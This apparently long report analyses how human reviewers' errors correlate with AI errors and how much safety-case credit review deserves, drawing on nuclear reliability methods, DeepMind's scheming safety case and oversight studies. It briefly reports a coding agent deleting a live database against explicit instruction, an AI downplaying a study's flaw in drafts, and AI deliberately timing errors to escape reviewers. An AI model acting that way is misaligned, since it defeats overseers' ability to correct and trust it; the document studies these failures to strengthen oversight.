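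The evidence that double checking helps is correspondingly thin. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, cite a comparison in which errors fell 29%, from 2.98 per 1,000 medications with one nurse to 2.12 with two. A second nurse who caught nine errors in ten would have reduced the rate to about 0.3. The comparison can't show whether the second nurses missed so many errors because the first had influenced them, because the same errors were hard for both, or because they barely looked. A systematic review summarized in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double checking is better than single checking, partly because most studies did not establish whether the checks were independent.

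Double checks also interrupt a second nurse's work, and each nurse may rely on the other to be careful. An organization that introduces blind review of AI output should expect the same problems. Reviewers can easily evade a rule that they must judge first by glancing at the AI's answer and writing it down as their own. Software that withholds the answer until the reviewer submits a judgment is harder to get around.

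### Different evidence, methods and people

Hiding the AI's answer doesn't help a reviewer whose evidence comes from the AI, but checking some of the original records can. The pharmacist in the earlier example couldn't tell which of the 1,000 AI summaries left out a penicillin allergy, but she could read some of the full records. If she picked 50 at random, she would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 20 omissions. She could then use an ordinary text search to look for "penicillin" in all the old letters. She could do both without reading all 1,000 records or relying on the AI to decide what matters.

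Automatic tools can check some things without sharing the weaknesses of the AI or the human reviewer. Ghanem recommends programs that follow fixed rules, such as memory-error detectors, and formal proofs, which show mathematically that software meets a written specification. These tools apply the same rules however plausible the code looks, so they can catch errors that are hard for both the AI and the reviewer, and errors that survived training because people tend to miss them.

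Automated tools catch only the kinds of errors they check for. A program that detects memory errors won't detect that any employee can open the payroll. A proof guarantees only that the software meets its specification, and only if assumptions about the compiler and hardware hold. If an AI writes both the software and the specification, one misunderstanding can affect both, and the proof will still succeed. Ghanem therefore argues that people should keep authority over the specification. They would then have a shorter document to review, but deciding whether a specification captures what people need can be harder than spotting a bug.

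Choosing reviewers with a different background may also reduce shared difficulty. In the earlier worked example, a specialist bored by routine work let through fewer errors than a reviewer with better test results. An organization could sort the AI's known errors by type and choose reviewers who are good at catching the most common types, even if they are less accurate in general. For example, a team could ask a security specialist, rather than another user of the same programming framework, to review an AI's code. The argument is sound in theory, but there is little direct evidence about which differences in training matter.

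Ghanem also recommends that experts regularly practise without the AI, to slow their drift towards its judgment. An organization might set aside one case in ten for reviewers to handle alone. This should preserve their skills, but a reviewer who has already picked up one of the AI's mistakes may repeat it unless someone provides the right answer afterwards. Practising beforehand also gave people no protection in the experiment with invented tissue images. Nobody has tested whether regular unaided practice prevents the drift over years.

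### What blinding leaves behind

Even perfect blinding doesn't change the fact that some questions are hard for both the reviewer and the AI. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, they still give the same wrong answer to 40.

Blinding also creates many disagreements. In the same example, the AI is right in 260 of the 320 disagreements, so comparing the answers exposes 60 of its errors but raises more than four false alarms for each one. An organization needs to decide in advance how to handle all 320, or people will settle them by habit, seniority or impatience.

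If delay does little harm and a mistake would be disastrous, the safest rule is to do nothing until the human and the AI agree. In the example, that would stop 60 of the AI's 100 errors and delay 260 correct answers. Where delay would do harm, a third person can decide. Breast-screening programmes do this, though Sossavi and colleagues note that their procedures vary substantially. In the British study, human arbitrators dismissed most of the AI's correct warnings about interval cancers. It is better to settle a disagreement with evidence that neither side has used, such as a laboratory test, the original document or a run of the program, because a third opinion may only show which answer looks more plausible.

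Because a full second judgment takes a lot of work, an organization could reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse. For other work, the reviewer might write down something shorter before seeing the AI's output. A programmer can write a few tests before reading the AI's code, and a doctor can list the facts she needs before opening the AI's summary. If allergies are on her list but missing from the summary, she will know to look for them. Writing these first should preserve some independence, though probably less than writing a complete answer would.

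The table matches each procedure to the routes to correlation that it can block.

| Procedure | Route it blocks | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first, with revision allowed | Influence, in part | Moderate; benefit depends on how often people switch | A full judgment by the reviewer, and less use of good advice |
| Judging first, with the answer locked | Influence | Strong in principle, but few direct tests | Duplicate work and many disagreements to settle |
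| Running the AI before it sees a human answer | Influence on the AI | Limited, but consistent | Very little |
| Other cognitive forcing, such as delays and questions | Influence, in part | Mixed, especially with language models | Time, complexity and users' dislike |
| Sequential unmasking with blind verification | Influence | Small experiments and known errors | Staff or software to control who sees what |
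| Independent double checks of medication | Influence | Weak, because few checks are independent | A second nurse's time, and interruptions |
| Reading or searching the original sources | Shared input | Strong in principle, but few direct tests | Much of the time that a summary saves |
| Rule-based tools and formal proof | Shared difficulty and training that leaves errors people miss | Strong for the properties they cover | Writing and checking the specification |
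| Reviewers with different training | Shared difficulty, in part | Mostly theoretical | Recruitment, and perhaps lower average accuracy |
| Regular practice without the AI | Long-run convergence | Untested over years | Losing the AI's help on those cases |

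## How much credit should a safety case give to human review?

After choosing a review procedure, an organization has to estimate how much safer the procedure makes the AI. Safety engineers call this taking credit for a layer. If they credit a reviewer with stopping nine tenths of the AI's errors, they are claiming a tenfold reduction in risk and can accept weaker safeguards elsewhere. Too much credit is dangerous even when the review is useful, because it can justify releasing a system that needed more protection.

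Suppose an AI errs in 1% of its outputs, and its reviewer missed 10% of the errors in a test that didn't involve this AI. If their failures are independent, multiplying the two rates gives undetected errors in 0.1% of outputs. In the worst case, the reviewer misses every error this AI makes, so the rate stays at 1% and the review should get no credit. To settle on a figure between these two, engineers can judge or measure how strongly the reviewer's failures depend on the AI's.

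### Dependence levels from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have long had to make this judgment, because a plant's safety can depend on several human actions in a row. An operator who misunderstands the state of the reactor may make a second mistake for the same reason as the first. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which has five levels of dependence between consecutive tasks. Each level has a formula for the probability of failing at a task when the previous one has failed. In the table, m is the probability of failure if the tasks are independent, and the last two columns apply the formulas to the reviewer above.

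| Dependence | Formula | Reviewer's miss rate on the AI's errors | Escapes per 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 10% | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19m) / 20 | 14.5% | 145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m) / 7 | 23% | 229 |
| High | (1 + m) / 2 | 55% | 550 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

Swain and Guttmann designed the levels for people operating equipment, so applying them to an AI and its reviewer is an analogy. All five formulas have the same form:

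miss rate on the AI's errors = m + k(1 − m).

Of the errors that an independent reviewer would catch, this reviewer misses a share k because of dependence. That share is 0% at zero dependence, 5% at low, 14% at moderate, 50% at high and 100% at complete dependence.

At high dependence, a much better reviewer hardly helps. Reducing m from 10% to 1% lowers the miss rate only from 55% to 50.5%, whereas it would cut escapes tenfold if the failures were independent.

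### Where human review falls on the scale

The formula also lets us place some earlier comparisons between people and AI on the THERP scale. The table shows people's error rate on all cases, their error rate on the cases the AI got wrong, and the k that these two rates imply.

| People and task | Wrong on all cases | Wrong where the AI was wrong | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchers answering questions about PDF documents | 17% | 38% | 25% |
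| Groups of five physicians, compared with the strongest model | 22% | 45% | 29% |
| Single physicians, compared with the strongest model | 49% | 70% | 41% |
| Lay majorities on 952 questions | 50% | 71% | 42% |
| First readers of British mammograms that preceded a cancer | 57% | 89% | 75% |

Four of the five values lie between moderate and high dependence. The fifth, from mammography, is above high dependence, partly because some of the tumours were invisible at the time. The people studied were answering questions or reading images, not checking an AI's output. They also didn't see the AI's answer, which could have influenced them and raised k further. An engineer who assumed low dependence for a typical reviewer would be assuming less dependence than any of these results show.

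### Levels that rest on judgment

Engineers seldom have such data for their own reviewers, so they have to choose a dependence level. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how risk analysts at the NRC should choose one with SPAR-H, a method that borrows THERP's levels. Analysts consider whether the same person or crew performs both actions, how close together the actions are in time and place, and whether new information might make someone think again. They then use a table to convert the answers into a level. The document tells analysts to depart from the table if they can justify it, and adds that better guidance on assigning levels is still in development.

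This freedom can greatly change the answer. In the example, choosing high rather than low dependence multiplies the escapes by almost four, and a developer eager to release a model has a reason to prefer the lower level. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, also criticize THERP because its separate levels do not consistently span the range of possible dependence. For example, it has no level between 14% and 50%, where most of the comparisons above fall. A newer model the NRC published in 2021 has analysts work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. That still takes judgment, but other people can dispute the analysts' specific reasons.

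The two older methods also differ in whether they assume dependence by default. According to Whaley and colleagues, THERP assumes it among small steps such as pressing buttons, so analysts have to justify independence. SPAR-H deals with larger events, each made up of several tasks, and treats dependence as the exception. Whaley and colleagues think two such events are dependent only if the same misunderstanding of the situation persists through both. New information from any source can correct the misunderstanding and break the dependence.

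Human review of AI output is closer to the cases where errors are usually dependent. The reviewer often checks an answer right after the AI produces it, and may rely on evidence the AI selected. Whaley and colleagues list a lack of feedback, misleading feedback and masked symptoms among the reasons to expect dependence, and reviewers of AI often face all three. Anyone who claims such a review is independent should therefore have to show what new information could change the reviewer's mind.

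SPAR-H also has a rule for successive checkers. Analysts assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker, whose miss would be the third error in a row, and at least high dependence for a third checker. Suppose three reviewers, each with a 10% miss rate, check the AI in the example. If their errors were independent, one error per 100,000 outputs would get past all three. Under the rule, about 13 would (1% × 10% × 23% × 55%), even if the first reviewer is fully independent of the AI. Whaley and colleagues limit the rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder, and allow exceptions with a good reason. They expect dependence if, for instance, the two people know and trust each other and the check doesn't use a form.

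### Common causes and the beta factor

For equipment, engineers often use a beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backups. Suppose two pumps each fail on 1% of demands and β is 10%. A common cause then disables both on 0.1% of demands. Separate failures coincide on another 0.008%, so both pumps fail on about 0.11% of demands, about 11 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

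A version of this model fits human review when reviewers cannot catch some errors from the information they receive. For example, the pharmacist who checked AI summaries could not catch the allergies that the summaries left out. If a tenth of the AI's errors are of this kind, and a reviewer misses 10% of the others, 19% of all errors escape. A second reviewer with the same miss rate, who is independent of the first on the catchable errors, reduces this to 10.9%, but no number of reviewers can reduce it below 10%.

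Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from years of failure records. Records of AI errors that got past reviewers are much scarcer, and each new model may make them outdated. An engineer who assigns a β to human review is therefore likely to be guessing, as when choosing a THERP level.

### Measuring the miss rate

The alternative is to test reviewers on errors that the AI made itself and on seeded errors, which are known mistakes that experimenters plant in the work. This is Ghanem's method for estimating the coincident-failure ratio in AI-written software, and the following version would suit other kinds of review:

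1. Run the AI on ordinary work, and find its errors by a method that neither the AI nor the reviewers use, such as a laboratory test or a full search of the original records.
2. Plant errors of the same types in other outputs, without using the AI to choose or write them.
3. Mix both kinds of error with enough correct outputs to keep errors about as rare as they are in practice.
4. Have the usual reviewers check the outputs under their usual time limits, without telling them which ones contain errors.
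5. Calculate the two miss rates for each type of error, with confidence intervals, and repeat the test when the model changes.

The main obstacle is the number of errors needed. To reliably distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 20% one, an experimenter needs about 200 planted errors and 200 of the AI's own. This allows a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and a 20% risk of overlooking a real one. Planting 200 errors is fairly easy, but an AI that errs 1% of the time has to produce about 20,000 outputs to make that many, and someone has to establish whether each output is correct. If each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes 667 hours. For an AI that errs once in 10,000 outputs, the experimenter needs two million outputs.

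Engineers can save time by showing reviewers the 200 errors among only 2,000 correct outputs, but reviewers who find an error every few minutes will probably be more alert than those who find one every few hours.

A safety case can sometimes use a smaller sample of errors, because it needs only the miss rate on the AI's own errors. If reviewers catch 29 out of 29, an engineer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10%. But reviewers who miss 5% on average will catch all 29 less than a quarter of the time. If reviewers miss 20 errors out of 200, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%, and a cautious safety case would use that figure instead of 10%.

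The seeded errors remain useful afterward. If reviewers miss 20% of the AI's errors but 10% of the seeded ones, managers know that the miss rate on seeded errors is half the real one. They can keep planting a few errors each week to check whether reviewers are getting worse, at least until the model changes.

Ghanem also suggests comparing how often reviewers override the AI with how often it is wrong. If an AI is known to be wrong in 1% of outputs and its reviewers reject only 0.2%, they catch at most a fifth of its errors. This check needs no planted errors, but it can show only that reviewers are doing badly, because a reviewer who rejects 1% of outputs might be rejecting the wrong ones.

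### Unrealistic seeds

Planted errors may be easier to catch than the AI's own. If an experimenter inserts a wrong dose into a correct summary, the dose may contradict the rest of the summary. If the AI had misunderstood the case from the start, the whole summary would fit the wrong dose. Experimenters can make planted errors more realistic by reusing errors that the same AI made earlier and someone later discovered. But this leaves out errors that nobody found, and an older model's errors may be easier to spot than its successor's.

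A low catch rate on easy seeded errors can still show that a review deserves little credit. Anthropic's paid testers let through 86% of plainly dangerous commands, so there was little reason to expect them to do better with subtle ones. But a high catch rate on easy errors is almost no evidence that reviewers will catch harder ones.

Ghanem recommends seeding partly because reviewers who know that some errors are planted stay more vigilant. The measured miss rate therefore applies only while the seeding continues. Ghanem also warns that an adversary who learns which errors are in the test can prepare for them, so organizations should keep the test set secret and replace it regularly.

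The test also cannot include errors that its own method of finding the truth overlooks. Unlike a missed tumour, a subtly wrong legal analysis or a hidden weakness in a program may never come to light. The measured miss rate is then too low, because the errors left out of the test are probably the hardest to find.

### Errors too rare to test

The errors that matter most may be too rare to measure. If an AI makes a potentially catastrophic error once in a million outputs, collecting 200 such errors would take about 200 million outputs. Engineers can build artificial examples or extrapolate from smaller mistakes of the same type, but they must then assume that reviewers respond to the real errors in the same way. This assumption fails if an AI deliberately chooses moments when its reviewer won't notice.

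Whaley and colleagues suggest that analysts never put the probability of a single human error below one in 100,000. Men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so an analyst who claims that an operator fails only once in a million times is ignoring the chance that the operator collapses. The smaller the calculated risk, the more such unlikely events matter. When a person reviews AI output, such events might include a screen that fails to load part of a document or a click on the wrong button.

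### DeepMind's safety case

Developers have so far tended to give human oversight credit based on qualitative arguments instead of numerical estimates. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compares the model to an employee. It argues that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of those people to cause severe harm. DeepMind's tests indicate that Gemini lacks that stealth.

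The April 2026 review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, objects that DeepMind left this oversight unspecified. It also raises several problems with the comparison:

- Ordinary oversight has failed to prevent severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 an erroneous software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.
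- AI can produce more work than people can realistically read, and may have skills that its reviewers lack.
- Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they may all fail in the same way.
- If AI helps write the monitoring and logging software that later oversees AI, the oversight is no longer separate from what it oversees.

The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents are weaker counterexamples than they may seem, because both were accidents and don't show that an employee could easily commit sabotage undetected. They show that one harmful change can pass a company's normal checks even when nobody tries to hide it, and an AI could make such a change by mistake. The reviewers also cite DeepMind's own experiments, in which models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. This suggests that a person's approval may depend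 on the model.

Unlike a thousand employees, who make different mistakes, a thousand copies of one model may repeat a single mistake, and a reviewer who doesn't recognize it may approve it every time. Any calculation of credit for human review should therefore account for whether escaped errors occur together, because two systems with the same average escape rate can carry different risks if errors cluster in only one of them.

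DeepMind had anticipated some of these objections. Its safety case acknowledges that people might trust AI more than they trust employees, that companies might weaken oversight to save money, and that AI works faster and on a larger scale. DeepMind argued that the case would still hold for the near future. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had not estimated these risks or explained why they are acceptable. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard of a deployment decision.

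The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm must typically be shown to have failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and no known method can establish a probability that low by testing a system's behaviour alone. Tests of human review have the same limit, so for harms this severe such a test can support only part of the safety case.

### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several kinds of protection, including reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes) and technical barriers such as sandboxes and automatic classifiers that block dangerous actions. Anthropic rates catastrophic harm from misalignment it already knows about as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from pervasive misalignment it has failed to detect as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

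METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

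On this view, most of the safety comes from what the models can't yet do. As they improve, the safety case will have to rely more on monitoring and human review, and evidence that was sufficient for a weak model may no longer be enough.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced that it will give outside evaluators more access.

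### Article 14 and the Dagstuhl framework

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it does not specify how well that oversight must work or set a maximum miss rate. High-risk systems include some of those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. Under Article 14, developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

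Article 14 comes close to requiring independence in one case, when a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though there are exceptions, including some for law enforcement and border control. Separate verification prevents one person from influencing the other, but both may start from the computer's match, as the fingerprint examiners did in the Mayfield case.

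The Act, as passed in 2024, set these requirements to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge how effective oversight is by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, a safety case earns no credit for assigning someone to review an AI's output until there is reason to think the review reduces harm. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

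Gaube and colleagues distinguish several layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs, as a radiologist does with an AI's report. In systemic oversight, developers or managers study the AI's performance over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. Only real-time oversight can stop an error before it takes effect, so only that layer belongs in a calculation of how often errors escape. But systemic oversight can keep the same error from escaping repeatedly when a reviewer fails to recognize it.

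### Choosing a figure without measurements

Until someone has measured a particular review, high dependence is a reasonable default for reviewers who have their own evidence and record a judgment before seeing the AI's. Under this default, even an excellent reviewer gets credit for stopping only about half of the AI's errors. Most comparisons between people and AI would support a less cautious default, but they leave out errors that nobody has discovered.

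Reviewers who see only what the AI selects for them should get no credit for catching omissions. The same applies to reviewers who lack the time or skill to check the work. Ghanem argues that such a person "is not oversight and should not be counted as such." *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* also warns of organizations that keep human review in name after losing the ability to scrutinize the AI. It recommends explicit human confirmation for medium-risk actions and independent verification channels for high-risk ones.

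An organization can earn more credit for human review by measuring how often its reviewers miss the AI's errors. If they miss 20 of 200, it can replace the default miss rate of 55% with 15%, which lowers its estimate of errors that get past review from 550 to 150 per 100,000 outputs. The lower rate applies only to the types of error, the model and the working conditions tested. If the AI might be trying to deceive its reviewers, a good result on its ordinary mistakes does not justify any numerical credit.

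## Does correlation defeat the safety argument for human-centered designs?

In a human-centered design, AI informs or proposes, and people decide and act. One argument for this design is that the AI's mistakes can't do serious harm unless a person makes a mistake too. Correlated errors defeat the strong version of this argument, which assumes the two mistakes are independent and seldom coincide. A weaker version survives, because a person who catches some of the AI's errors still makes harm less likely. Even the weaker version fails if people accept a worse AI because someone is checking it.

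### The argument and its premises

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" as an alternative to AI that acts on its own. LessWrong's *Tool AI* gives his example of Google Maps, which plots a route but leaves the driving to the user. In a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky writes that such a tool has no overarching "want", and that it scores possibilities and displays its conclusions.

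*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. People could ask it to justify each step of an explanation, as scientists do when they review each other's work.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that good design can combine high levels of both automation and human control. In fields such as medicine, law and finance, "there may be time for alert decision makers to reflect" on a recommendation, consult colleagues or investigate further. Shneiderman also starts from the belief that "people are different from computers", though mainly to argue that each should do what it does best.

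None of these texts sets out the whole safety argument, but together they suggest its premises:

1. The AI only advises.
2. Its advice has no effect until a person acts on it.
3. The person would usually notice a serious error before acting.
4. The person's mistakes have different causes from the AI's.
5. Serious harm therefore requires two separate failures, which will rarely coincide.

Each route to correlation weakens at least one premise.

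| Route | Premises weakened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty | 4 | The same case can be hard for a person and an AI that work in different ways |
| Influence | 2, 3 and 4 | The AI's answer can stop the person from looking further, and if the person always follows it, the AI is in effect deciding |
| Shared input | 3 and 4 | The person can't notice a fact that the AI left out |
| Training on human approval | 3 and 4 | Training removes the errors that people notice |
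| Long-run convergence | 3 and 4 | The person may lose the skill to spot errors or adopt the AI's own |

Premise 1 depends on how people use the AI. Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail that permits or blocks other AI systems' actions. In that role it does more than advise, and an action can go ahead without human review.

Shneiderman's designs don't depend on premise 3 alone. In one example, hospital patients squeeze a trigger to give themselves pain medicine. An interlock prevents another dose for 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over a few hours. A control centre also monitors hundreds of the devices. The interlock works even if the patient, the software and the staff all make the same mistake. Shneiderman also acknowledges that people struggle to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act, and that they may lose skills they need when automation fails.

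### The case that people fail differently

One objection to premise 4 is that people share blind spots too. Knight and Leveson's students made the same programming mistakes even though they worked separately. Ghanem replies that the premise only requires a human reviewer to overlook a particular AI's errors less often than another AI would, which is possible even if people share blind spots with one another.

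By this standard, a person can be worth adding even if a second AI is more accurate. Suppose an automated checker misses 20% of an AI's errors. A second automated checker would miss 25% of all errors, but 90% of those the first one misses. A person would miss 40% of all errors, but only 70% of those the first checker misses. Adding the second checker leaves 18% of the errors undetected, while adding the person leaves 14%.

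Ghanem's evidence that people and models fail differently comes mostly from attacks. For instance, attackers can disguise malicious software so that an AI classifier passes it, but they have to preserve the harmful behaviour, which a human analyst can still examine. This evidence is weaker for ordinary mistakes, where studies have found that human and model errors partly overlap.

Ghanem also gives people three tasks that don't require them to be good at spotting errors: deciding what a system should do, answering for the results, and stopping it in an emergency. If an attacker corrupts data that several AI systems learned from, all their checks may fail together, so someone outside those systems needs the power to shut them down.

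None of these tasks requires a person to approve every action, so Ghanem's case for keeping people involved doesn't support every human-centered design. Ghanem would let AI act alone when people can easily undo the action and an independent tool can verify it. A person would still approve actions with serious or irreversible effects, such as changes to code that controls who can log in. In one incident Ghanem describes, a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to leave the system unchanged, but the data could be recovered from a stored snapshot.

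Ghanem predicts that when an AI takes many actions, auditing a sample of them will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits Anthropic's experiment, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew.

### The case that human oversight is often nominal

Green (2022) argues against premise 3 in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

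Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people from an algorithm's errors:

- An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official rubber-stamp them.
- Officials often use their discretion badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate, while American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.
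- Guidance on meaningful oversight often asks for explanations of the algorithm's output, but explanations can make people trust wrong answers more.

The London police accepted the algorithm's errors, so their mistakes were correlated with the algorithm's, whereas the American judges added errors of their own by rejecting advice that was often sound. Making reviewers more sceptical might therefore improve the London police's decisions but worsen the American judges'.

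Green's more serious charge is that weak oversight makes bad algorithms acceptable. Suppose an agency would let an algorithm decide alone only if it erred in at most 1% of cases. The agency accepts one that errs in 4% because it assumes that officials reviewing the decisions will catch nine errors in ten, leaving 0.4% of decisions wrong. If the officials catch only four in ten, 2.4% are wrong, more than twice the limit the agency set for an algorithm without review.

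Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who put a system into use to the people who work with it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

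In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, provided that the judges kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the score unless it can change sentences, in which case its errors can change them too. The same dilemma applies to any AI adviser.

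People can avoid repeating an assistant's errors by checking its advice against something else before following it. A driver can see that the road Google Maps recommends is closed, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions like the judge's, so it may understate how well people can review a program they can run or a citation they can look up. Even with predictions, a study that Green cites found that child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

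Green doesn't want governments to abandon human oversight. Green's proposal would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and little time, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025). Ghanem accepts much of the same evidence about human weakness, but concludes that organizations should design reviews to protect the reviewer's independence and then measure whether they do.

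### The case for building and measuring independence

If whether a reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's depends on the particular combination of person, AI and procedure, Ghanem can be right about one review and Green about another. Changing only the procedure should then change how many errors the review misses.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested two ways of organizing AI-assisted social science. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to propose research questions, design studies and write papers. In the first, the AI also wrote the code for the data and statistics, and no step needed human approval. In the second, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the study design and the final paper. Serious failures occurred in 72 of 100 runs of the first setup and 16 of 100 runs of the second.

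A further 80 runs, 20 for each combination, separated the two safeguards. The table shows how often each combination failed.

| | Human checkpoints | No human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

With fixed code, four of 20 runs failed when there were human checkpoints and seven of 20 failed when there were none, a difference that could easily be chance. Across both kinds of code, 13 of 40 runs failed with checkpoints and 21 of 40 without, which could still be chance.

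Zhu and colleagues report a failure rate of 70% with neither safeguard, 35% with fixed code alone, 45% with checkpoints alone, and 20% with both. These results are close to what two independent filters would produce. Fixed code alone cut failures to 50% of the 70% rate and checkpoints alone cut them to 64%, so if the two worked independently, together they would leave 70% × 0.50 × 0.64, or about 22.5%. Zhu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the safeguards strengthen each other, because removing both raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, while removing each alone raised it by 15 and 25, but independent filters would also show this pattern. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate correlation, but this is some evidence that a human check and a rule-based one can fail separately.

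The counting method favours the checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a person stopped the study because of a flaw, since no bad paper came out. If every rejection counted this way, rejecting 43% of studies at random would have reduced failures from 35% to 20%. The results don't show how many sound studies the checkpoints stopped, or how carefully the reviewers worked.

The checkpoints seem to have done more than reject at random. In the larger experiment, 35 of the 100 runs with both safeguards had study designs that couldn't support their conclusions, yet only 16 runs counted as failures of any kind. The safeguards therefore seem to have kept at least 19 of the 35 from counting as failures.

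One study compared rural and urban residents to measure how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation. This works only if inflammation was following the same trend in both groups before the scheme, and a test in the fixed code showed that it wasn't. The AI played down the problem in its early drafts, but the person at the final checkpoint refused to approve the paper. Unlike many of the officials in Green's examples, that person had evidence that didn't depend on the AI's account.

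### Safety methods that depend on the same judgment

Human review is usually one layer among several, and Dung and Mai ask whether those layers would fail together. They compare seven methods for making AI safe against seven conditions that could defeat them:

- developers' unwillingness to bear the cost of safety
- extreme or sudden gains in capability
- early tendencies to deceive
- collusion between AI systems
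- emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour
- tasks whose results are as hard to judge as to produce
- training that generalizes in dangerous ways

The table counts how many of the seven conditions could defeat each method, and singles out the one most relevant to human review.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Fails if judging is as hard as doing |
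|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the AI's answers | 5 | Yes |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates them using written principles | 6 | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | 6 | Yes |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear | Yes |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter how the AI represents concepts such as honesty | 2 | No |
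| Scientist AI | The AI explains and predicts without pursuing goals | 1, and 2 unclear | No |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result | 2 | No |

The four methods that rely on someone judging the AI's output all fail if judging is as hard as doing the work. Human review of a finished system, which Dung and Mai don't cover, has the same weakness. By contrast, debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, dangerous generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

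Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory", and it rests on their own judgment instead of experiments. The table doesn't measure correlation, because two methods can share a weakness without failing on the same occasions. Dung and Mai also inconsistently list iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their summary, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

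### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Human review may become less useful as AI improves, because the errors that remain may be harder for people to see. In Zöller and colleagues' study, for example, physicians missed more of the strongest model's errors than of the weakest model's. Dung and Mai expect human feedback to fail once an AI's abilities far exceed its raters', because the raters can no longer tell whether its claims are true.

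This doesn't make a better AI more dangerous on the same work. If a reviewer misses half of an AI's errors, at worst they will miss all of its successor's. That would double the share of errors that escape, but fewer would escape in total if the successor made less than half as many. The danger comes from giving the better AI more work, or work where mistakes do more harm, while assuming that the reviewer still catches half of its errors.

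Which errors remain also depends on how developers train the AI. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors people miss, which training on correctness can avoid.

### AI checkers as the alternative

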